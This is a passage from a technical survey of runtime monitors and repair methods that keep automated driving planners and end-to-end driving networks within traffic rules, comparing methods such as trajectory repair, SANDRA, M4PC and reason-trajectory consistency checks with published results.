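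*AgentSpec* (2025) turns such rules into checks that run during the drive, each with a trigger, a condition and an action. With FixDrive's rules, Apollo passed all the runs in these scenarios. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules without examples from driving, they worked in five of the eight scenarios. *ProbGuard* lets whoever installs it choose whether to stop the car, alert a person or call a planner.

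### Keeping the beginning of the plan

A different approach ensures that the car can drive the repaired plan. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) keeps the planner's trajectory for as long as possible and replaces only the end.

One of their examples is a stop-line rule that requires a car to stand in front of the line for 3 seconds before it enters the junction. A program first splits the formula into simpler statements. The plan satisfies the rule if any one of them holds throughout:

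- The line was not in front of the car a moment ago.
- The line stays in front of the car.
- No stop sign applies.
- A traffic light controls the junction.
- The car has already stood in front of the line for 3 seconds.

A *SAT solver*, a program that searches for truth values satisfying a logical formula, then picks a statement to make true. It starts with the one that seems easiest to change, as measured by the model predictive robustness described earlier. In the example, it first picks the statement about the past, which no manoeuvre can change, and then picks "the line stays in front of the car".

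The program then finds the latest moment at which a manoeuvre such as full braking can still achieve this. The original plan crosses the line after 3.0 seconds, and braking must start by 2.4 seconds, so the program keeps the first 2.4 seconds of the plan. From there, it computes the sets of positions that the ego vehicle can reach without breaking the rule, and an optimiser finds a smooth trajectory through them. These sets are slightly too large, so the trajectory may still break the rule. The program therefore checks the trajectory and returns it only if it complies.

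REDriver has no such final test of the whole trajectory, but it is faster. A repair by the other method took 114 milliseconds on average, more than 40 times as long as REDriver's check. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.6 metres in that time.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 recorded scenes from German roads in which a driver broke a rule, and compared it with two methods that plan a new trajectory from scratch:

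| Rule | Repair succeeded | Replanning by optimisation | Replanning by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Priority at a junction | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

On motorways, repair's advantage was mainly speed. At junctions, it also succeeded far more often, though partly because the optimisation method could only represent the area where two routes cross as a larger, simpler shape, which often left no room for a solution.

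The method also ran in a Volkswagen van with a planner that ignored stop lines. The van stopped in front of the marked line, as required, but waited about 5 seconds instead of 3 because the sensor software was slowing the computer down. Such a delay is harmless at a stop line but would be a greater problem if the repair had to begin within a few tenths of a second.

### Verifying a manoeuvre first

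Reachable sets can also rule out a bad manoeuvre before a planner works out the details. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model ranks a few options, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane". Another program translates each option into an LTLf formula, adds the traffic rules, and computes which positions the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying both. If at any moment in the next few seconds there are no such positions, the program rejects the option and tries the next one.

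In one example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first two choices were to move right while accelerating and to move right at the same speed. Both failed the collision check because of a vehicle ahead. The third choice, slowing down in the current lane, passed.

Lin and colleagues then added three traffic rules, and the third option failed too. The car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another of the three rules prohibits unless there is a reason. SANDRA therefore switched to its fail-safe trajectory and braked to a standstill. The formula for abrupt braking counts a fail-safe action as a valid reason, so abrupt braking was allowed on the fail-safe trajectory but not for any other option.

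SANDRA can give a stronger guarantee against collisions than against traffic violations by the ego vehicle. Its collision check can consider every movement that other road users could make within the assumed traffic rules and physical limits, but its check of the ego vehicle's compliance with traffic rules uses only the most likely movement of each road user. A manoeuvre that SANDRA verifies as lawful can therefore become unlawful when another driver does something unexpected.

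The language model is the slowest part of the process. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average and a small local model took 0.67 seconds, while verification took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for the model's answer. The model is useful for choosing among the safe options.

### When no compliant plan exists

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the light turns red when the stop line is 10 metres away. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it will cross the line on red whatever the monitor does. Braking at 4 m/s², it would stop 14 metres past the line, perhaps in the path of crossing traffic.

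A repair can also come too late. If the line is 14 metres away, braking at 8 m/s² would still stop the car in time. But if the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to find the repair, the car travels another 2.8 metres, and the remaining distance is too short to stop in.

The methods handle such cases differently:

| Method | What it changes | What it guarantees | If it finds no compliant plan |
|---|---|---|---|
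| REDriver | Usually one variable at one waypoint, and simple commands | A higher smoothed score | Sends on the altered plan |
| FixDrive | The planner's settings, between drives | Nothing for a new situation | Another query, offline |
| Trajectory repair | The end of the plan | The returned plan satisfies the formula for the predicted traffic | Hands over to a minimum-violation planner or a fail-safe trajectory |
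| SANDRA | The choice of manoeuvre | No collision if others stay within the assumed limits, and compliance for the most likely traffic | Carries out a fail-safe trajectory |

REDriver's algorithm raises the score as far as its single change allows, but it cannot report that a repair is impossible. The control module therefore receives an altered plan that may still break the rule, with no warning that the repair failed.

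Trajectory repair reports when it fails, so another planner can choose the least bad violation, but it can report failure even when a lawful plan exists. Splitting the formula makes the rule stricter, so the program can miss a plan that switches from one way of satisfying the rule to another. Of the 25% of repairs that failed for the priority rule, some probably had a lawful solution, while in other scenes the recorded driver had already waited too long to comply. The published success rate does not separate these cases.

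A fail-safe trajectory prevents a collision under its assumptions, but it often means braking, the response that repair was supposed to replace. Lin and colleagues measured how often SANDRA had to use it on a simulated motorway. They ran three traffic settings 30 times each and compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving agent built on a language model. The ranges cover the three settings:

| Version | Runs without a collision | Time steps (of 30) with no collision and no rule broken | Time steps on the fallback |
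|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8–12 | none |
| SANDRA, collision check only | 100% | 13–17 | 4–8% |
| SANDRA, collision check and traffic rules | 100% | 20–21 | 26–27% |

Adding the traffic rules made the car more lawful, but it spent about a quarter of its time emergency braking and still broke at least one rule in about a third of the time steps. In most runs, the car began too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had no lawful option at the start. The figures are therefore probably worse than they would be for a car that had obeyed the rules from the beginning of its trip, though other drivers can create the same situation at any time by cutting in. Lin and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules or adding trajectory repair to reduce the number of emergency stops, but have not yet tested either.

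## Monitoring end-to-end driving models

REDriver can correct a plan only because Apollo's modules send it the plan and the predicted traffic. An end-to-end model sends no such messages, and anything it detects is represented only by unlabelled numbers inside the model.

A monitor for an end-to-end driving model has no list of objects where it can look up the colour of a traffic light, and no forecast of where other road users will be in 3 seconds. If the network outputs only steering and acceleration for the next moment, the monitor also has no plan to check in advance. A rule like "slow almost to a halt within 3 seconds" is then hard to enforce, because a single acceleration command gives little information about the car's speed 3 seconds later.

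Many end-to-end models are less closed than this. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, point out that most modern designs also output things like detected objects, because this makes the network easier to train and debug. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) often produce a written reason as well. A monitor can choose from these sources:

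| What the monitor reads | Which models provide it | What the monitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | All | The scene, once a second perception system has interpreted it |
| Commands or trajectory | All | What the car is about to do |
| Detected objects, lanes, waypoints | Models trained to output them | The network's own reading of the scene |
| Internal activations | Models whose owner allows access | Signs that the network is in an unusual state |
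| Stated reason | Many VLAs | A manoeuvre and its cause, in words |

A monitor can also get its information from outside the driving system. In the competition with 20 automated vehicles, Jian and colleagues put their legal monitor in the boot of each car, where it received the trajectories of the car and the surrounding traffic. The monitor needed no access to the driving systems. But the traffic was virtual, so its positions were known exactly. On an ordinary road, the monitor would need its own perception.

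### Unfamiliar input and internal activations

Some monitors detect unusual inputs to the driving network. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary driving images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image differs from the training images.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) adapted SelfOracle to a driving VLA and tested two versions on 100 planned trajectories, nine of which human annotators had judged unsafe. One version flagged three of the nine and raised 16 false alarms. The other flagged none of the nine and raised three false alarms. The original SelfOracle may do better in the setting it was built for.

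Other monitors read the network's activations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains a linear model on a VLA's activations to estimate how much of a task remains. The model learns only from successful runs, in which the remaining share falls steadily. If a task usually takes 20 seconds, about half should remain after 10, and a much higher estimate suggests something has gone wrong. This adds little computation because the VLA already produces the activations. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) looks for signs of approaching failure in the internal numbers from which a VLA generates its actions.

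Neither kind of monitor contains traffic rules. A progress monitor applied unchanged to driving might flag a car that falls behind schedule while waiting at a long red light, but not one that runs the light and stays on time. A monitor trained on recorded drives would classify rolling through a stop sign as normal if the recorded drivers often did it.

An unusual or mistaken output can also be harmless. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, a network mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a lorry, but the car still keeps a safe distance from it. These monitors can usefully warn that the network may be unreliable, but a regulator couldn't learn from their alarms which rule the car was about to break.

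### How M4PC corrects a command

The Clausthal monitor already ran beside an end-to-end network in 2020, but it only had to find lidar points in the car's path. M4PC, by Toledo and colleagues, has to interpret the scene. It receives the camera images, the car's speed and the command that the driving system has just produced. Each check has four steps:

1. UniAD, an existing driving network, finds objects in the images and marks out the lanes.
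2. A second program places both on a plan view of the road and adds relations, such as which lane a traffic light controls. This gives a scene graph.
3. The monitor queries the graph to find which rules apply. Each applicable rule permits a range of commands, and the monitor works out which commands lie in all of these ranges.
4. If the driving system's command is not among them, M4PC substitutes the nearest one that is.

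Toledo and colleagues wrote six rules based on Virginia's driving code. All six limit the acceleration command, where −1 is full braking and 1 is full acceleration:

| Precondition, tested on the scene graph and speed | Permitted command |
|---|---|
| Something is within 10 m ahead in the lane | −1.00 to −0.25 |
| The light for the lane is red or yellow | −1.00 to −0.25 |
| Nothing is within 25 m ahead in the lane, and there is no red or yellow light and no stop sign | 0.25 to 1.00 |
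| The light is green and nothing is within 10 m ahead in the lane | 0.25 to 1.00 |
| The car is moving and a stop sign is within 10 m | −1.00 |
| The car is standing, a stop sign is within 10 m, and nothing is within 7 m ahead in the lane | 0.75 |

Suppose a car is rolling towards a stop sign 8 metres away, with a van 6 metres ahead, and the network outputs a command of −0.40. This satisfies the rule about the van but not the one about the stop sign. Only −1.00 satisfies both, so M4PC brakes fully.

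The method works only if some command satisfies all the applicable rules, and M4PC relies on the developer to ensure this. The first and last rules in the table conflict when a car is standing at a stop sign and another vehicle is 8 metres ahead in its lane. The first rule requires braking, while the last requires an acceleration of 0.75. The researchers used both rules for one of their three test systems. A program can search recorded scenes for such conflicts, but it will find only those that occur in the recordings.

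The rules that require acceleration on a clear road or at a green light are also risky, because they apply even when the car is already at the speed limit or a pedestrian is about to step into the lane from the side. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that M4PC enforces its written rules even when doing so breaks unwritten ones.

### Results on three driving systems

The researchers tested M4PC in CARLA on TCP and Interfuser, two of the learned systems from the earlier experiments, and on Pylot, which is modular. Each drove ten routes five times. One version of M4PC used exact scene graphs from the simulator and the other built its own from camera images. Multiplying the published averages by the 50 drives gives these totals:

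| | No monitor | M4PC, exact graphs | M4PC, own graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP: stop signs ignored | 55 | 6 | 10 |
| TCP: collisions with vehicles | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Interfuser: red lights run | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| Interfuser: collisions with pedestrians | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| Interfuser: car blocked | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| Pylot: stop signs ignored | 22 | 0 | 12 |
| Pylot: red lights run | 27 | 19 | 26 |

M4PC did well on stop signs even with graphs built from images, but with those graphs it prevented only one of 48 red-light violations across Interfuser and Pylot. Toledo and colleagues attribute this to UniAD, which struggles to detect distant traffic lights. Exact graphs solved the problem for Interfuser but helped Pylot much less. The permitted range may be part of the reason, since a command of −0.25 satisfies the rule regardless of the car's speed or distance from the line.

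TCP's collisions with vehicles rose from 5 to 11 when M4PC built its own graphs. The researchers attribute this to giving TCP only the two stop-sign rules and no rule against collisions. But TCP had only two collisions with the same rules and exact graphs, so errors in the graphs, or chance, must account for some of the increase.

Sometimes a pedestrian or cyclist got stuck in front of Interfuser. Without a monitor, the car would push slowly forward, hit them and continue its route. M4PC kept the car stationary, which is clearly better, but the car stayed blocked because M4PC has no planner that could find a way around.

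CARLA also gives each drive a score that combines progress with penalties. TCP's average rose from 76.9 to 80.0 with M4PC's own graphs, but scores varied by more than 20 points between drives, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Interfuser averaged 59.4 without a monitor. With M4PC's own graphs, it averaged 60.1 according to the paper and 67.8 according to Toledo's dissertation. Only the improvements for TCP and Pylot with exact graphs have some statistical support.

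### Slow perception and single scenes

One check with M4PC's own graphs takes 0.84 seconds, of which UniAD takes 0.79 and the rules about 0.001. The results above are from tests with two checks per second, which was possible only because the simulator paused while M4PC was calculating. Toledo repeated the test at one check per second, close to M4PC's actual speed. TCP then ran 42 stop signs instead of 10, and its average score fell below its score without a monitor.

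At 50 km/h, a car travels 11.7 metres in the 0.84 seconds between checks, so it can pass through the stop-sign rule's whole 10-metre zone without being checked. Faster perception would help, and so would a longer zone, though UniAD is less accurate at longer distances.

M4PC is also limited to rules that can be applied using a single scene. For example, seeing that the light is red is enough to determine the right command. Right of way at a stop sign depends on earlier scenes, so M4PC cannot enforce the rules SceneFlow was designed for, although both use scene graphs. Toledo leaves correcting violations of such rules to future work.

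### Using the network's own detections

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard for TFv6, a recent end-to-end model, also replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one, but it avoids the slow second perception system by using the objects, road layout and waypoints that TFv6 itself outputs. It adds no learned component.

Its limits depend on speed and distance. For a red light, the guard first computes the highest speed from which the car can still stop before the line:

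> v<sub>stop</sub> = √(2 × braking rate × distance)
>
> highest permitted command = (v<sub>stop</sub> − current speed) / v<sub>comfort</sub>, kept between −1 and 1

Suppose the line is 18 metres away, the braking rate is 4 m/s² and the scaling constant v<sub>comfort</sub> is 5 m/s. Then v<sub>stop</sub> is 12 m/s. A car at 14 m/s must brake with a command of −0.4 or lower, while a car at 10 m/s may still accelerate gently. M4PC would require −0.25 or lower from both. The guard also weakens the limit when the network's prediction of the light's colour is uncertain.

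The researchers tested the guard in CARLA on 100 short routes with unfamiliar objects or layouts, running each route three times. With the guard, the share of routes that TFv6 completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and the share with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. However, the share penalized for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more routes timed out. On matching routes with familiar objects, clean completions fell by one percentage point.

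If TFv6 misses a red light completely, the guard misses it too. For obstacles, the guard is partly independent of the network because it uses radar, which detects any solid object on the planned path, whether or not the network recognises it. In one test, the guard intervened when the car was heading for a painted wall that the network had mistaken for open road. However, radar cannot detect the colour of a light. The guard is also limited to slowing the car, like an emergency brake.

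### Comparing a plan with its stated reason

If a VLA gives a reason for its actions, a monitor can also check whether its trajectory matches that reason. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, first writes a short reason, such as slowing down for a red light, and then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues treat the reason as a specification for the trajectory. This makes sense only if the reason is sound, so they first checked whether it was.

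The 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories came from simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. Without looking at the trajectory, annotators counted a reason as reliable if the camera images supported it, the manoeuvre was safe, and the manoeuvre followed from the stated cause. Fifty of the 150 reasons failed. Of these, 43 relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle described as ahead that was really in the next lane.

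Reliability depended strongly on the manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre in the stated reason | Reliable reasons |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Following another vehicle | 40 of 52 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |

The sample includes few yielding cases, but the pattern is a problem for a traffic-law monitor because many of the harder rules apply to lane changes and yielding. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the figure of a third is not an estimate for ordinary driving. NVIDIA has released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may do better.

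In 26 of the 100 pairs with a reliable reason, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. A language model, the *judge*, was used to detect these mismatches automatically. It scored the match between each reason and its trajectory from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 triggered an alarm.

With raw coordinates alone, judges often mistook a bend in the road for a change of lane. In one case the reason was to move slightly left because of a rubbish bin, and the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the *right* of the car's original heading. But the lane itself curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, exactly as stated. The best monitor therefore also receives the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map:

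| Monitor | F1 | False alarms on 74 matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of phrases, no judge | 0.38 | 13 |
| Judge with coordinates | 0.56–0.62 | 15–28 |
| Judge with coordinates and lane position | 0.65–0.82 | 4–22 |

Of the four judges the ranges cover, Claude Opus 5.5 performed best, finding 21 of the 26 mismatches with four false alarms, but the researchers did not measure its speed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached an F1 of 0.78 and took 3.75 seconds per check, while Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times per second. Only Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, came close to that rate, at about 0.1 seconds per check, and it had the lowest F1 of the four. In a test with a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two alarms in a row removed most false alarms but reduced the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

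Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). The counts are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. With lane information, every judge flagged all seven unsafe mismatches. The judges also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe trajectories, far too many for a monitor that brakes after each alarm.

The test of the monitors excluded cases with unreliable reasons, but on the road nobody filters these out beforehand. The full set of 150 contained 17 unsafe trajectories, and 8 of them came with an unreliable reason, so the test left out almost half of the dangerous cases. Yu and colleagues consider automatic screening of reasons a necessary next step.

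### Why a matching reason does not make a plan legal

A stated reason usually names one manoeuvre and one cause, but several legal duties can apply at the same moment. One stated reason that the annotators accepted was to turn right because a one-way sign pointed that way. Any trajectory that turns right matches this reason, including one that cuts off a pedestrian on the crossing or turns without signalling.

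The reason can also describe an illegal manoeuvre. For example, "Overtake because the vehicle ahead is slow" matches a trajectory that crosses a solid line. The annotators were supposed to reject reasons that broke a safety-related traffic law, but the monitor doesn't check for this. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable reasons, five matched their reason, so even a perfect comparison of reason and trajectory would have missed a third of them.

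A mismatch between the text and the trajectory does not imply a violation either. If the text describes a lane change but the car stays in its lane, the car has probably not broken any law. Of the 26 mismatched trajectories, 19 were safe.

Comparing the written reasoning with the planned trajectory can also miss errors, because the same network produces both. If the network overlooks a red light, it may write that the road is clear and plan to drive on, so the two outputs agree. Training can strengthen this agreement. Yu and colleagues note that the developers of an earlier Alpamayo model rewarded it for trajectories that matched its reasons. They also cite experiments in which the written reasoning influenced the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION. For a model like ORION, the text is weak evidence of why the car acted as it did.

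The comparison is most useful when the reason is a legal duty. If the text reads "slow down for the red light" but the trajectory does not slow down, the network has evidently detected the light and failed to act on it. This failure resembles Waymo's school-bus fault.

### Training the network on the rules

An obvious remedy for a network that breaks traffic rules is to train it to follow them. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) argues that planners with strong benchmark scores can still break basic rules because they learn the rules only indirectly, from demonstrations in which difficult cases are rare.

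T4PC, an earlier method by the group behind M4PC, explicitly includes the rules in training. A program builds a scene graph for each training image and determines which rules apply. Training then penalizes the distance between the network's output and the permitted range. For example, if the network outputs 0.35 at a red light, where the nearest permitted value is −0.25, the distance is 0.60. The weight of this penalty grows for rules that the network keeps breaking.

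In tests on stored images from a town not used in training, a network trained on one rule at a time broke the four rules about braking and accelerating 34% to 80% less often. The gains were smaller when complete driving systems drove the ten simulated routes five times each. TCP ignored 47 stop signs instead of 55. Interfuser ran 14 red lights instead of 21, a better result than M4PC achieved with its own graphs. But Interfuser also hit slightly more vehicles and ran out of time on nine drives instead of three.

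*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards instead. The VLA first learns to imitate an expert driver. It then generates four possible actions for each image, and a program scores them against three UK Highway Code rules on speed, following distance and yielding to vulnerable road users. A separate penalty keeps the actions close to the expert's.

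The VLA passed 97.6% of rule checks on about 3,600 test images, up from 92.9% before the rewards. It now slowed down in every situation that required yielding, which it had never done before. Violations of the following-distance rule remained at about 6%.

Imitation alone had also produced a pass rate of only 43.6% for speed on icy roads, which the researchers take as a sign that the expert itself broke the rule. But some of the "icy" roads may have just been wet, because they recorded the drives in clear and rainy weather and used a vision-language model to label the road surface.

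The same program supplied the rewards and scored the test, so 97.6% measures how well the VLA learned to satisfy that program. If the labels or formulas misrepresent the Highway Code, the VLA will learn those errors in training. The test also used stored images, and the VLA's actions did not control a car.

Even an accurate training signal only makes violations less frequent. A runtime monitor is still needed to check whether each plan is legal, particularly in situations unlike the training data. The monitor should have its own source of information about the scene, because reusing the labelling model from training would repeat that model's errors.

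Training and monitoring can work well together. With exact graphs, TCP with both T4PC training and M4PC ignored one stop sign in 50 drives, compared with 47 for training alone and 6 for M4PC alone. For Interfuser, however, adding the training to M4PC raised the number of red lights run from 2 to 7. Five of the seven were at the same place, where the light changed suddenly and the version without T4PC training had stopped in time. The trained version also tended to hit vehicles from the side, while M4PC's rule covered only objects straight ahead. A developer who retrains a network therefore has to test the monitor with it again, even if the rules and the monitor's code are unchanged.
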